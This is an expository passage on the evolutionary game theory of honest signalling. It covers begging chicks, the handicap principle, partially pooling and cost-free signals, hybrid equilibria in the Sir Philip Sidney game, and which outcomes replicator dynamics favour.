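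In one example, Lachmann and colleagues use a begging model that Godfray published in 1991, in which a parent decides how much food to give a chick. With Godfray's numbers, a chick that already gets the amount its parent prefers would gain inclusive fitness at a rate of 0.04 per extra unit of food, so the cost of begging has to rise at the same rate at that point. Lachmann and colleagues constructed a cost curve that does this while keeping the cost to every honest chick below 0.001.

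However, the bend has to come at a different point for each chick, so the cost of the same amount of begging must depend on the chick's condition. Lachmann and colleagues accept that this may not happen in nature. If the cost comes mainly from attracting predators, it is the same for every chick, and honest begging will be costly.

They thought punishment was a more likely source of sharp bends. Male sparrows have black throat patches that indicate fighting ability and cost very little to grow, but other birds attack a male whose patch exaggerates his strength. A peahen can't test a male's genetic quality this way before mating, so she needs a signal that is costly to produce. If birds sometimes misread a patch, though, they will attack some honest males too, and the equilibrium cost rises.

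### How many honest costs are there?

In 1999, Nöldeke and Samuelson used Godfray's model to argue that the cost of honest begging must be proportional to the fitness the parent loses by feeding the chick. Számadó, Czégel and Zachar (2019), in *One problem, too many solutions*, showed that this follows only if the cost does not depend on the chick's condition. If it does, a cost proportional to the chick's gain from the food keeps begging honest just as well.

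For a parent whose offspring are full siblings, the first cost is 1.5 times the parent's loss and the second is three quarters of the chick's gain. Both formulas remove the same incentive to exaggerate. At the amount the parent prefers to give, the chick gains twice as much from the last bit of food as the parent loses, so both formulas assign that bit the same cost. The totals differ because earlier food was worth more to the chick. Weighted combinations of the two formulas also keep begging honest, so there are infinitely many possible costs, though some combinations give a negative cost for some chicks.

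Számadó, Zachar and colleagues (2023), in *Honesty in signalling games is maintained by trade-offs rather than costs*, extended the result to a wide class of signalling games. They write the signaller's fitness as *B* + *T*, where *B* is its benefit from receiving an amount *z* of the resource and *T* is the effect on its fitness of asking for that amount. Let *ẑ* be the amount that the receiver prefers to give. Near *ẑ*, honesty requires that

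*T* = *D* − *B*′(*z* − *ẑ*) − (½*B*″ + *ε*)(*z* − *ẑ*)² + …,

where *B*′ and *B*″ are the slope and curvature of the benefit at *ẑ*. The term with *B*′ cancels what the signaller would gain by asking for slightly more. The squared term, with *ε* above zero, makes any small departure from *ẑ* reduce fitness. *D* is the effect of signalling on an honest signaller, and it can be negative (a cost), zero or positive (a benefit). It depends on the signaller's condition, not on how much it asks for, so it changes the fitness from every nearby request by the same amount and gives the signaller no reason to prefer one over another. Számadó and colleagues found that free and beneficial honest signals are also possible when benefits and costs multiply instead of adding.

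They attribute the costly signals in earlier models to two additional assumptions: that a stronger signal always costs more, and that the lowest-quality signaller sends no signal and bears no cost. Together these rule out cost-free or beneficial signals. Both assumptions may be realistic in some species, but honesty does not require them.

The formula covers only small departures from the honest request, as Számadó and colleagues acknowledge, and staying silent can be a large one. In Maynard Smith's game, a needy signaller at a relatedness of 0.5 would rather stay silent if the signal cost more than 0.8, so the equilibrium cost can be arbitrarily low but can't exceed 0.8.

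### What is left of the handicap principle

Számadó and colleagues conclude that the handicap principle "can be fully rejected", and their mathematics supports this if the principle is meant to cover all honest signals.

In *The trade-offs of honest and dishonest signals*, Számadó, Zachar and Penn (2023) add that a cost is not sufficient for honesty either. In Maynard Smith's game, a request that costs everyone the same can separate needy signallers from healthy ones only because *a* is larger than *b*. If the two losses were equal, healthy signallers would accept any cost that needy ones would, so the cost would not guarantee honesty. Számadó, Zachar and Penn argue that honesty depends on different signallers facing different trade-offs between what they invest in a signal and what they gain from it. Where the trade-offs are the same, they expect dishonesty, as when an edible butterfly can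 grow the same warning pattern as a toxic one. They want biologists to abandon the word "handicap".

In *Honest signalling made simple*, a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, Chisausky, Bergstrom and colleagues agree that the handicap principle is false as a general law but defend a narrower idea, which they call the handicap hypothesis. According to this hypothesis, honesty can result when a signal is costly and costs more for the animals that the receiver would rather not reward. They argue that this remains a valid explanation wherever those conditions hold. They regard costly and nearly cost-free signals as two ends of a continuum, because the cost to honest signallers depends on the shape of the cost curve. Field research is needed to determine which end is more common in nature.

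The two sides agree on most of the mathematics. Both hold that signals can stay honest because lying would be costly, and that honest signallers don't always have to bear a cost. They differ mainly over whether "handicap" is still a useful name for the cases where honest signallers do bear one. Chisausky and colleagues' definition of a handicap model, which they admit is somewhat arbitrary, excludes Maynard Smith's game, the standard textbook illustration of Zahavi's idea, because only the benefits differ between signallers in that game.

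For begging chicks, the choice of name matters less than which chick bears the higher cost of begging. Honesty can have a low cost only if a false request costs a full chick more than a true request costs a hungry one. Chisausky and colleagues suggest that begging may instead cost the hungry chick more, since it has less energy to spare. Begging could still be honest, because the hungry chick also gains more from the food. But if lying costs the full chick at least *b* − *kd*, begging then costs the hungry one even more. Unless something else makes lying costly, such as a parent that punishes false begging, the hungry chick's cost is at least the minimum that Maynard Smith's game predicts for honest signaling.

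## Signals shared by several levels of need

A hungry chick may make the same call as a starving one. Its parent then learns that the caller needs food, but not how badly. Biologists call an equilibrium partially pooling when some levels of need share a signal and others have their own. The two-state game has no such equilibrium, because two states either share a signal or they don't. With three or more states, sharing can remove much of the fitness loss that full honesty requires, and sometimes all of it.

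Lachmann and Bergstrom (1998), in *Signalling among Relatives II. Beyond the Tower of Babel*, showed that the Sir Philip Sidney game has many outcomes in which several levels of need share a signal. Earlier models of continuous need excluded these outcomes by using a differential equation to find the signaller's strategy. This method assumes that the signal changes smoothly with need, but a shared signal stays the same over a range of need and then jumps.

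### Three levels of need and four stable outcomes

In Lachmann and Bergstrom's introductory example, the signaller is equally likely to be desperate, needy or healthy, with a fitness of 0.3, 0.6 or 0.9 respectively if it doesn't get the resource. The donor is equally likely to be weak or strong, with a fitness of 0.7 or 0.9 respectively if it gives the resource away. Whoever consumes the resource has a fitness of 1. The signaller therefore loses 0.7, 0.4 or 0.1 by going without, while a weak donor loses 0.3 by giving and a strong one loses 0.1.

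Lachmann and Bergstrom do not state the relatedness, *k*, in their example, but the donors' choices imply that it is between about 0.43 and 0.55. A donor gives when *k* times the average loss of the signallers that send a signal is larger than its own loss. Weak donors help a signaller that they know to be desperate, so 0.7*k* must exceed 0.3, and *k* must be above 3/7. They refuse when the desperate and the needy share a signal, which makes the average loss 0.55, so 0.55*k* must be below 0.3, and *k* must be below 6/11. One half, the value for full siblings, is within this range.

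When *k* is one half, the game has these four equilibria. The cost column gives the range of costs over which nobody would switch signals, and the last two columns give average inclusive fitness when each signal has the lowest cost in its range.

| Who shares a signal | Weak donors give to | Strong donors give to | Cost of the signals | Signaller | Donor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| everyone | nobody | everyone | none | 1.275 | 1.350 |
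| nobody | the desperate | the desperate and the needy | needy: 0.025 to 0.175; desperate: 0.125 to 0.275 more | 1.300 | 1.338 |
| the desperate and the needy | nobody | the desperate and the needy | 0.025 to 0.175 | 1.250 | 1.350 |
| the needy and the healthy | the desperate | everyone | desperate: 0.125 to 0.275 | 1.325 | 1.338 |

The bottom row shows how the ranges are calculated. Strong donors give to everyone, so the desperate signal affects only the decisions of weak donors, which are half of the total. With a weak donor, a needy signaller that copied the signal would avoid a loss of 0.4 but would count half of the donor's loss of 0.3, for a net gain of 0.25. Its average gain over all encounters would be 0.125, so the signal must cost at least that much to deter copying. A desperate signaller gains an average of 0.275 from the same signal and will accept any cost up to that.

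Lachmann and Bergstrom used signal costs of 0, 0.1 and 0.2 to illustrate the equilibrium in which each level of need has its own signal. These costs do not quite work, because a needy signaller would gain 0.125 by sending the desperate signal, which costs only 0.1 more. According to a formula later in their paper, the difference must be at least 0.2 − 0.15*k*, which is above 0.1 at every relatedness *k* that fits the donors' choices. Raising the desperate signal's cost to 0.25 fixes the example.

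Neither signallers nor donors do best under full honesty, where each level of need has its own signal. Signallers do best when only the desperate have their own signal, while donors do best when there is no signalling or when the desperate and the needy share a signal.

### Which groupings can be stable

The table omits one possible grouping, in which the desperate and the healthy share a signal and the needy send a different one. Lachmann and Bergstrom proved a theorem that rules it out. When donors' conditions cover the whole range from 0 to 1, a grouping can be stable at some set of signal costs if and only if it is contiguous, meaning that for any two groups, every signaller in one is needier than every signaller in the other.

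The proof relies on donors treating everyone who sends a shared signal as having the group's average need, since they can't tell the senders apart. If one signal persuades more donors to give than another, switching to it helps a signaller only with the donors whose decision it changes. With each of those donors, the signaller avoids its own loss but counts *k* times the donor's loss against that benefit. All signallers face the same donors and the same extra cost, so their gains from switching differ only because their own losses differ. Needier signallers gain more because they would lose more without a donation.

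If the healthy and the desperate share one signal while the needy send another, some signallers will switch. If the needy signallers' signal is more persuasive, it is worth its cost to them and worth even more to the desperate, who would switch to it. If the shared signal is more persuasive, it must be worth its cost to the healthy, so the needy would want to send it too.

The same reasoning shows that every grouping of need levels into contiguous ranges can be made stable. The difference in cost between neighbouring signals has to equal what a signaller on the boundary would gain by switching. Needier signallers gain more than this difference, so they send the costlier signal, while less needy ones gain less and don't.

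The theorem needs a small qualification. If two groups have the same average need, donors respond to both signals in the same way, and if both signals are free, nobody has a reason to switch. The three-state example contains such a case, since the desperate and the healthy together lose 0.4 on average, the same as the needy. But donors then act as they would if nobody signaled.

The levels of need that share a signal are contiguous, which limits how badly the signal can mislead. A parent may be unsure whether a caller is starving or merely hungry, but starving and full chicks can't share a call if the chicks in between use a different one. Lachmann and Bergstrom conclude that pooled signals remain "essentially honest" even though they don't convey full information.

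The theorem still allows a wide variety of signalling systems. One example, called Zeno's partition, splits the range of fitness at one half, one quarter, one eighth and so on, giving infinitely many signals that each cover a range of need. Since many groupings are stable in the same setting, two bird species with identical needs and relatedness could differ in how many calls their chicks use and in what each call means.

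### Letting a rare type blend in

Partial pooling can stop a rare kind of signaller from raising the cost of honest signalling for everyone else. Lachmann and Bergstrom illustrate this by removing the healthy signallers from the three-state example. The needy are then the best-off signallers and can signal for free. The desperate need a signal that costs at least 0.125, again with *k* at one half.

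Then a single healthy signaller joins the population. For each type to keep its own signal, the needy signal must cost at least 0.025, or the newcomer will copy it. The cost of the desperate signal must rise by the same amount to keep needy signallers from copying it. Every existing signaller loses an extra 0.025, and its donor's inclusive fitness falls by half that amount. In return, strong donors avoid giving to one individual, the healthy newcomer.

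If the newcomer sends the needy signal instead, no signal has to cost more. A strong donor that meets the newcomer gives it the resource and loses 0.05 in inclusive fitness, but such meetings are very rare in a large population. All the other signallers are as well off as before.

With these numbers, donors benefit from distinguishing healthy signallers from needy ones when more than a third of all signallers are healthy, provided there are enough needy ones that strong donors would otherwise give to both. Exactly a third are healthy in the table, so the donor's averages come in equal pairs. Signallers never benefit from the distinction on average, because the needy and the desperate lose 0.025 each and the healthy lose the same amount in help they no longer receive.

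### Free requests when need comes in degrees

Sharing a signal among several levels of need can lower its cost, in some groupings to zero. Bergstrom and Lachmann (1998), in *Signaling among relatives. III. Talk is cheap*, showed that such cost-free signals exist under very general conditions and leave both players better off than either no signaling or costly signaling that reveals every level of need.

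The simplest case has two messages, asking and staying silent. In Johnstone and Grafen's continuous game, all levels of fitness from 0 to 1 are equally likely. If both messages are free, and signallers with a fitness below *t* ask while the rest stay silent, a short calculation shows what *t* must be.

1. Askers have a fitness between 0 and *t*, so their average loss is 1 − *t*/2. For silent signallers it is (1 − *t*)/2.
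2. A donor gives when its own loss is less than *k* times the average loss behind the message. A request therefore persuades donors with losses up to *k*(1 − *t*/2). Silence persuades only those with losses up to *k*(1 − *t*)/2.
3. Asking changes the decision of the donors between these two limits. They make up a fraction *k*/2 of all donors, and their average loss is *k*(3 − 2*t*)/4.
4. A signaller exactly at the cut-off would lose 1 − *t* without the resource. It counts the donor's loss at the rate *k*, so it is indifferent between asking and silence when 1 − *t* = *k*²(3 − 2*t*)/4.

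Solving for *t* gives

*t* = (4 − 3*k*²)/(4 − 2*k*²).

Signallers with a fitness below *t* stand to lose more than the borderline signaller, so they prefer to ask, while those above *t* prefer to stay silent. Donors already respond as well as they can to what they hear, so neither side gains by changing strategy.

The result agrees with Lachmann and Bergstrom, who worked out what a request must cost to keep any chosen cut-off stable: (*k*/2)[1 − *t* + *k*²(*t*/2 − 3/4)]. Setting this to zero gives the same *t*. (The line before it in their derivation has a wrong sign, but the formula itself is right.)

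Because all levels of fitness are equally likely, *t* is also the proportion of signallers that ask. The last column below gives the share of the variance in need that is explained by whether the signaller asked.

| Relatedness (*k*) | Cut-off (*t*) | Share of variance revealed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 75% |
| 0.75 | 0.80 | 47% |
| 0.5 | 0.93 | 20% |
| 0.25 | 0.98 | 5% |

Between clones, the signal divides the range of need in half, which is as informative as two messages can be. Between full siblings, 93% of signallers ask, so a request reveals very little about need. Silence is much more informative, because a silent signaller would lose at most 0.07 by going without the resource.

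The message becomes less informative at lower relatedness because the signaller has more reason to exaggerate. The donor's threshold for giving is 1/*k*² times the signaller's threshold for wanting the resource, so the donor would do exactly what the signaller wants only if it believed the signaller's loss was 1/*k*² times its true size. This factor is 1 for clones, which have no reason to exaggerate, and 4 for full siblings. A fairly well-fed sibling therefore gains by asking, because the donor treats it as having the average need of all who ask, which is much greater than its own. Only a signaller with almost nothing to gain from the resource finds this exaggeration too large and stays quiet.

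Even so, at a relatedness of one half, both players do better with free requests than with silence or costly full honesty, as Bergstrom and Lachmann found. The signaller averages 1.117 with free requests, 1.109 when nobody signals and 1.083 when signals are costly and fully honest. The donor averages 1.283, 1.281 and 1.260 respectively. The advantage over silence is tiny, and most of the benefit comes from avoiding the cost of full honesty. The two free messages beat costly full honesty for both players up to a relatedness of about 0.96. Above that, full honesty costs so little that its extra information is worth having.

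A lower cut-off would make a request more informative, but the request would have to be costly. If only the needier half of signallers asked, a request between full siblings would have to cost 0.094, and signallers would average 1.090, less than they would without signalling. Lachmann and Bergstrom's graph for this relatedness shows that, of all the ways to split signallers into two groups, the one with a cost-free request is best for them.

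When the cut-off lies above the free point, the cost moves to the other message, sent by signallers that don't want the resource. This can happen even between clones, whose interests are identical. Suppose that clones use two messages and split at a fitness of 0.9. A signaller with a fitness of 0.8 belongs to the worse-off group, so donors treat it as having the group's average of 0.45. Lachmann and Bergstrom point out that it would rather tell a "white lie" and pass for one of the healthiest, whose average of 0.95 is closer to its true fitness. Only a cost on the healthy message, 0.1 with these numbers, stops it. They suggest that cells in one body might use such a system, wasteful as it looks, if only two signals were available and each had an unavoidable physiological cost.

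### The same problem in economics

Economists had already developed a theory of free messages between parties whose interests partly agree. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, studied an informed sender and a receiver whose action affects them both. They showed that in equilibrium the sender divides the range of possible facts into intervals and reports, in effect, only which interval the truth lies in. This is a contiguous grouping with free signals. Kono and Kandori (2021), in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982) "Strategic Information Transmission"*, corrected some mistakes in the original proof that these equilibria exist, but the theorem itself was sound.

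In the standard example, which Dean's *Cheap Talk* (2017) presents for a course on game theory, a fact is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 1. The receiver wants its action to match the number, and the sender wants the action to be higher by a fixed amount, *β*. With two messages, the cut-off between them is at 1/2 − 2*β*. The "low" message therefore covers a smaller range as *β* grows, and once *β* reaches 1/4, no informative message is left.

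Full siblings in the Sidney game disagree more than this over most of the range, yet they can still sustain two free messages because the signaller's wish to exaggerate is proportional to its need. A signaller that would lose nothing has no wish to exaggerate, so some group at the healthy end always prefers silence.

Extending the calculation shows that any number of free messages is possible at any relatedness above zero, but the extra ones cluster at the healthy end, where they are almost useless. Three messages between full siblings would have boundaries at losses of 0.005 and 0.072, so the third would only distinguish the healthiest half a percent.

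Crawford and Sobel also found that, under some further assumptions, both parties prefer the equilibrium with the most intervals if they must choose before the sender learns the facts. Information benefits both when it is free, but may not when it is costly.

Free messages can also convey nothing. The economists' counterpart of the no-signalling equilibrium is the *babbling equilibrium* (*Signaling Games*, 2007, glossary), in which the sender may talk but its messages don't depend on what it knows. Dean stresses that free talk can never rule out this equilibrium.

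### How much need has to vary

Biologists have objected that free signals convey little and require unusual conditions. Brilot and Johnstone make the first objection in *Cost, competition and information in communication between relatives*, where they find free signals relatively uninformative, especially at low relatedness. The table of cut-offs also shows free signals becoming less informative as relatedness falls.

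Brilot and Johnstone also found that competition among signallers can make each one less inclined to display. In the two-message game this could make requests more informative, because when 93% of signallers ask, discouraging the least needy would bring the split between asking and staying silent closer to even.

The second objection is more damaging. *The limits to cost-free signalling of need between relatives* concluded that free signals are likely to be stable only when need varies a great deal. The two-message calculation indicates roughly how much. Suppose the signaller's loss is equally likely to take any value between a minimum above zero and a maximum. A free request can then be informative only if the maximum is more than 4/*k*² − 3 times the minimum. Any variation is enough for clones, but the ratio must exceed about 4 at a relatedness of 0.75 and 13 between full siblings.

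Johnstone and Grafen's game always meets this condition because its healthiest signallers lose nothing by going without the resource. A real brood meets it if some chicks are nearly full. If even the best-fed chick would lose a tenth as much as a starving sibling, every chick would make the request, which carries no penalty, and the parent would learn nothing.

These limits narrow the range of animals to which the mathematics of cost-free signals is likely to apply, but they don't make the mathematics wrong. They also don't count against pooling in general, because a brood in which need varies too little for cost-free requests can still have two or three calls if there is a suitable cost at each boundary.

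Bergstrom and Lachmann offered their result partly to explain measurements suggesting that begging takes nestlings little energy. Those measurements fit free pooled signals, but they also fit the almost free separate signals that Lachmann and colleagues constructed three years later. To tell the two apart, a biologist would have to find out whether chicks with different levels of need beg in the same way.

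Broom and Ruxton (2013) argue in *On the evolutionary stability of zero-cost pooled-equilibrium signals* that pooled equilibria are unstable if signals can vary continuously. A chick that shares a call with less needy chicks would benefit from standing out, perhaps by calling a little louder or longer, and this finer signal would invade and break up the pool. They conclude that a pooled equilibrium is stable only if something physical limits the range of signals, and they think such limits are uncommon in nature.

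Lachmann and Bergstrom had anticipated part of this criticism. They argued that whether a new call spreads depends on how donors respond to it, and that some responses keep signalers with different levels of need using the same call. They added that fully honest equilibria have the same weakness, since the usual models don't specify how a receiver reacts to an unfamiliar signal either.

A new call that costs nothing would also have trouble invading. Between full siblings, most askers would like the parent to think them needier than the average asker. If a slightly different call came to mean "very hungry", most of them would switch to it, and it would soon mean no more than the old one. It could keep its meaning only if it cost more. Broom and Ruxton's argument is therefore stronger where calls vary in cost as well as form and parents naturally respond more to a louder call, as may well be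 true of begging.

### Misheard and unheard requests

Lachmann and Bergstrom also considered a noisy medium, in which a donor sometimes mistakes one signal for another. Only contiguous groupings can be stable here too, and a needier group's signal must also be at least as likely to obtain the resource as a less needy group's, even after allowing for mistakes.

Noise lowers the signal cost needed to keep requests honest. In one example, full siblings play the continuous game with two signals, the needier half of signallers asks, and donors hear each signal correctly nine times out of ten. A request then needs to cost 0.06, compared with 0.09 if donors never make mistakes. The required cost is lower because a false request is less likely to get through, and because donors are more cautious about the requests they hear, so fewer of them change their decision.

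Lachmann and Bergstrom note that both players could benefit from a worse medium, and this happens in their own example. With perfect hearing, the signaller averages 1.090 and the donor 1.266. When one signal in ten is misheard, the averages rise to 1.097 and 1.271, because the saving in signal cost outweighs the lost information. Both players would do better still without any signalling.

In *Strategic Inattention in the Sir Philip Sidney Game*, first posted in 2019, Whitmeyer found that the right degree of inattention to signals never makes the donor worse off and sometimes makes it better off, in some cases without any loss to the signaller. Whitmeyer also showed that, for the donor, choosing how much attention to pay is equivalent to choosing the best noisy medium.

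In the two-state running example, with *k* and *m* both at 0.5, suppose a request costs only 0.05, half the minimum honest cost. If the donor answered every request, a healthy signaller would gain 0.05 by lying. Now suppose the donor misses half of all requests and keeps the resource when it misses one. A false request is worth 0.1 when the donor hears it, or 0.05 on average, which is no more than it costs. A needy signaller still gains 0.4 on average from asking, so it keeps asking.

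Compared with no signalling, honest requests raise this inattentive donor's average payoff from 1.175 to 1.1875 and the signaller's from 0.85 to 1.025. Half of the needy signallers still go without, but all of them would if nobody signalled.

Donor inattention is hard to maintain. Once requests are honest, a donor does better by answering every one it hears, so a rare donor with sharper hearing would have an advantage. As such donors spread, lying would become advantageous again and requests would no longer reliably indicate need. Inattention can therefore support honesty only if signallers can tell how attentive their own donor is and adjust to it, or if something prevents selection from improving the donor's attention. For example, a parent that spends half its time away from the nest looking for food will miss many calls however good its hearing is.

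## Partly dishonest requests, and which outcome evolves

Requests that only slightly reduce the signaller's chance of survival can stay honest if donors miss half of them, but selection for sharper hearing would undo this. Such requests can still carry some information when donors hear them all. Some healthy signallers ask while others stay silent, and donors answer only some requests, a mixture economists call a hybrid equilibrium. Huttegger and Zollman (2010), in *The Limits of ESS Methodology*, describe one in the Sir Philip Sidney game. It is not an evolutionarily stable strategy, and they suspect that biologists have found few mixtures like it because most searches look only for evolutionarily stable strategies.

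### Why neither honesty nor lying takes over

Kane and Zollman give three conditions for the hybrid:

- *a* > *d*/*k* > *b*. A donor that knew the signaller's state would give to a needy signaller but not to a healthy one.
- *b* > *c* + *kd*. Asking is too cheap to stop healthy signallers from lying when donors answer.
- *d* > *k*[*ma* + (1 − *m*)*b*]. A donor that knew only the average loss would keep the resource.

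In the running example, *a* is 1, *b* is 0.3, *d* is 0.4, and *k* and *m* are both 0.5. Let asking cost 0.05, half the minimum honest cost. All three conditions then hold, since 1 > 0.8 > 0.3, 0.3 > 0.25 and 0.4 > 0.325. The players' best choices now go round in a circle:

1. When signallers ask only if needy, donors do best to give when asked.
2. When donors give if asked, signallers do best to ask in either state, because a successful lie is worth 0.1 to a healthy signaller and costs 0.05.
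3. When everyone asks, a request tells donors nothing about need, so they do best never to give.
4. When donors never give, asking is a waste. Signallers that ask only when needy waste less than those that always ask, so honesty gains ground and donors have a reason to listen again.

Kane and Zollman compare this to matching pennies, a game in which two players each show a coin. One wins if the coins match, and the other wins if they differ. A player who always shows heads is easy to beat, so each has to mix heads and tails.

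The cycle can end at the fourth step. While donors are unresponsive, a signaller that never asks does even better than an honest one because it wastes nothing on requests. If enough signallers stop asking before donors start responding again, signalling disappears from the population.

At the hybrid equilibrium, each side mixes its behaviour so that the other gains nothing by changing. Donors are indifferent between giving and keeping when the average loss that requesters would suffer if refused is *d*/*k*, or 0.8. Needy signallers would lose 1 and healthy ones 0.3, so five requests in seven must come from the needy. Out of 100 signallers, 50 are needy and all of them ask, so 20 of the 50 healthy ones must also ask. This means that 40% of healthy signallers lie.

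A healthy signaller loses 0.05 by signalling and gains 0.1 if the donor answers, so donors must answer half of all requests to make it indifferent between lying and staying silent. A needy signaller still does better by asking, since a half chance of gaining 0.8 is worth 0.4, much more than the 0.05 it loses by signalling.

For other values, the two shares are

healthy signallers that ask = *m*(*ka* − *d*) / [(1 − *m*)(*d* − *kb*)]

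requests that donors answer = *c* / (*b* − *kd*).

*The Effects of Finite Populations and Selection on the Emergence of Signaling* (Harrington, Ozisik and Pollack) gives equivalent formulas, with the first written as the share of signallers that are honest.

The 40% could mean that every healthy signaller asks at random four times in ten, or that 40% of signallers always ask while the other 60% ask only when needy. Likewise, each donor may answer half of the requests it receives, or half of the donors may answer all requests and the other half none. The average payoffs are the same either way.

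### Cheaper requests and less responsive donors

The cost of asking, *c*, appears in the formula for how many requests donors answer, but not in the formula for how many healthy signallers ask. Under these formulas, lowering *c* doesn't increase lying, though one might expect it to.

| Cost of asking | Healthy signallers that ask | Requests that donors answer | Signaller's average | Donor's average |
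|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.09 | 40% | 90% | 1.165 | 1.144 |
| 0.05 | 40% | 50% | 1.025 | 1.158 |
| 0.01 | 40% | 10% | 0.885 | 1.172 |
| nobody signals | 0% | none made | 0.850 | 1.175 |

If the signal cost fell and donors kept answering as often, every healthy signaller would ask. Donors would then do better to keep the resource, so they would answer less often, until healthy signallers no longer gained by lying. As the cost approaches zero, donors answer almost no requests, and the hybrid merges with the silent outcome, in which they never give. Requests remain as informative as before, since five in seven are still true.

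The last column shows that the donor is slightly worse off than if nobody signalled, as it is in every hybrid of this kind. Because the donor is indifferent between answering a request and ignoring it, the information is worth nothing to it on average, and its relative has still lost fitness by asking. Only needy signallers gain. Quanta Magazine (2013) reports that partial honesty solves the problem that costly honesty can leave both players worse off than silence, but in the Sidney game it does so only because the signaller gains.

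When asking costs 0.05, the inattentive donor also answers half of all requests, but it averages 1.1875 because no healthy signaller lies to it. An attentive donor would answer every request if all were honest, so it is willing to refuse only if some are dishonest.

The frequency of need does not affect whether honest requests are stable, but it does affect how often healthy signallers ask in a hybrid equilibrium. If a quarter of signallers are needy, 13% of healthy ones ask, compared with 93% if 70% are needy. If more than five sevenths are needy, the third condition fails, because donors would keep giving even if everyone asked.

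### Liars and shared signals

The hybrid resembles the partially pooling equilibria in which a hungry chick and a starving chick make the same call. In both, the donor learns something about the signaller's need from a request, but not its exact level. Kane and Zollman point out that under partial pooling, all signallers with the same need behave alike. In the hybrid, one healthy signaller may ask while another, equally healthy, stays silent. The hybrid can therefore exist even when there are only two levels of need, which makes partial pooling impossible.

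Silence is also more informative than a request. In the example, a silent signaller is certain to be healthy, while a request raises the chance that the signaller is needy from one half to five sevenths.

In a hybrid, honest and dishonest signallers face the same costs and benefits and do equally well, so the liars are not a special type with unusually low costs or large needs. This differs from the version of the Sidney game that Johnstone and Grafen published in 1993, in which most signallers are honest and a distinct minority cheats. Biologists often cite that version for the idea that signals need only be honest on average.

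The hybrid can also arise between non-relatives. Bergstrom, Zollman and Huttegger (2013), in *Between cheap and costly signals*, found hybrids in models of begging, where signallers differ in what they gain from a response, and of courtship, where they differ in what a signal costs them. They argue that partial honesty explains communication at least as plausibly as costly signalling, without needing large costs.

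### From stability to origin

Huttegger and Zollman argue that biologists have often treated a proof that an outcome is stable as an explanation of how a population reached it. Maynard Smith's algebra does not show how honest signaling would evolve in a population where nobody asks, or where chicks and parents behave more or less at random.

To find out, a theorist needs a rule for how populations change. The usual choice is the replicator dynamics, in which strategies with above-average fitness become more common and those with below-average fitness become rarer. If *x* is the share of signallers using a strategy, *f* its average fitness against the current donors, and *F* the average fitness of all signallers, then

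rate of change of *x* = *x*(*f* − *F*).

Suppose a fifth of signallers use a strategy whose fitness is 0.1 above the average. Their share starts to grow at 0.2 × 0.1, or 0.02 per unit of time. The shares of donor strategies change by the same rule, with fitness measured against the current signallers. A change on either side alters the fitness of strategies on the other, so a strategy can spread for a while and then decline.

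The rule describes an enormous population whose members meet at random and pass on their strategies unchanged. It leaves out mutation and chance, so the starting share of each strategy determines what follows. An outcome's basin of attraction is the set of starting populations that lead to it. Researchers usually estimate the size of a basin by drawing many random starting populations and counting how many reach that outcome.

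Under the replicator dynamics, an honest population returns to full honesty after a small disturbance. A silent population usually becomes silent again too, but its mix of donor strategies may have changed, because some of those strategies have the same fitness when nobody asks.

Populations near the hybrid lose the strategies that are not part of it and then cycle. Lies become common, donors stop responding to requests, lies become rarer, and donors start responding again. Huttegger and Zollman call the hybrid a "spiraling center". Kane and Zollman's diagram shows that once only the hybrid's two signaller and two donor strategies remain, the population follows a closed loop around the mixture and never settles on it. In the example, a biologist who sampled such a population once might find far more or far fewer than 40% of its healthy members lying.

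### Why honest signalling is hard to reach

Huttegger and Zollman began with the case most favourable to communication, in which the players are clones and have identical interests. Even then, some starting populations evolved to a state in which no one signalled, especially when need was very common or very rare.

They compare this with a game that the philosopher David Lewis introduced in 1969, in which a sender and a receiver share all their interests and signals are free. Even then, honest signalling does not always evolve. With two equally likely states, two signals and two responses, nearly every starting population develops perfect communication. But many populations never do when one state is nine times as likely as the other, and about 5% get stuck with partial communication when there are three equally likely states.

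When the players' interests conflict and requests are costly enough to be honest, honest signaling often has a small basin of attraction. In some of the games that Huttegger and Zollman studied, fewer than 20% of random starting populations evolved honest signaling, and most of the rest ended up making no requests. The hybrid equilibrium, in which requests are only partly honest, had a considerably larger basin in comparable games with less costly requests.

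The running example suggests why cost matters so much. Compare a signaller that asks when needy with one that never asks, in a population where some donors give when asked and the rest never give. An answered request is worth *a* − *kd* to a needy signaller, so asking pays only if the share of responsive donors is greater than

*c* / (*a* − *kd*).

This share is about 6% at a cost of 0.05, 12.5% at the minimum honest cost of 0.1, and 62.5% at a cost of 0.5. Honest requests would be stable at a cost of 0.5, but they could not spread until most donors were already prepared to answer them.

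Donors face the reverse problem. Answering honest requests benefits them only when they meet a signaller that asks. If few donors are responsive at first, askers may disappear before responsive donors can spread. Raising the signal cost deters dishonest requests, but it also removes askers faster, which makes it harder for honest signalling to get started.

### A thousand games

Huttegger and Zollman's simulations used particular values for the costs and benefits, so they may have picked unusual games. Kane and Zollman instead drew *a*, *b*, *c*, *d*, *k* and *m* at random from between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely, and kept 1,000 games in which the players' interests conflicted and honest signalling was an equilibrium. For each game they drew 1,000 random starting populations and followed them for 10,000 generations.

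Honest signalling was an unlikely result. In almost half of the games, its basin of attraction was extremely small. It was most likely where the signal cost was only slightly above the minimum, as the calculation for the running example suggests.

Kane and Zollman then drew another 1,000 games that met the three conditions for the hybrid. They followed these for 50,000 generations because populations change slowly near the hybrid. The hybrid was much more likely to evolve in these games than honest signalling had been in the first set. It evolved most often when the fitness lost by making a request was small but not close to zero. When the loss was close to zero, the hybrid was so close to the silent outcome that populations had trouble reaching it.

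But the two sets contained different games, so the comparison can't show what would happen in a species that had both a low-cost signal and a high-cost one. Kane and Zollman therefore built a third version of the game in which the signaller could stay silent, send a request that cost less than *b* − *kd*, or send one that cost more. The high-cost request could support full honesty, and the low-cost one could support a hybrid. They again drew 1,000 games at random and followed each population for 50,000 generations.

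In the vast majority of games, more starting populations reached the hybrid than reached full honesty. Honesty had the advantage only where both requests were very cheap for their kind, with the expensive one barely above the minimum and the cheap one close to free. (The extra signal also allowed a second type of hybrid, with needy signallers using both requests. It needs such an exact match between the costs that a randomly drawn game has no chance of containing it.)

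Kane and Zollman conclude that full honesty backed by costly signals should be rare in nature and partial honesty more common, and that this may explain why several field studies found low signal costs. The simulations support the first conclusion but are weaker evidence for the second, because low costs are also consistent with free pooled signals and with signals that are costly only for liars. Kane and Zollman acknowledge that they compared the hybrid with only one rival explanation.

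### Other kinds of evolution and other populations

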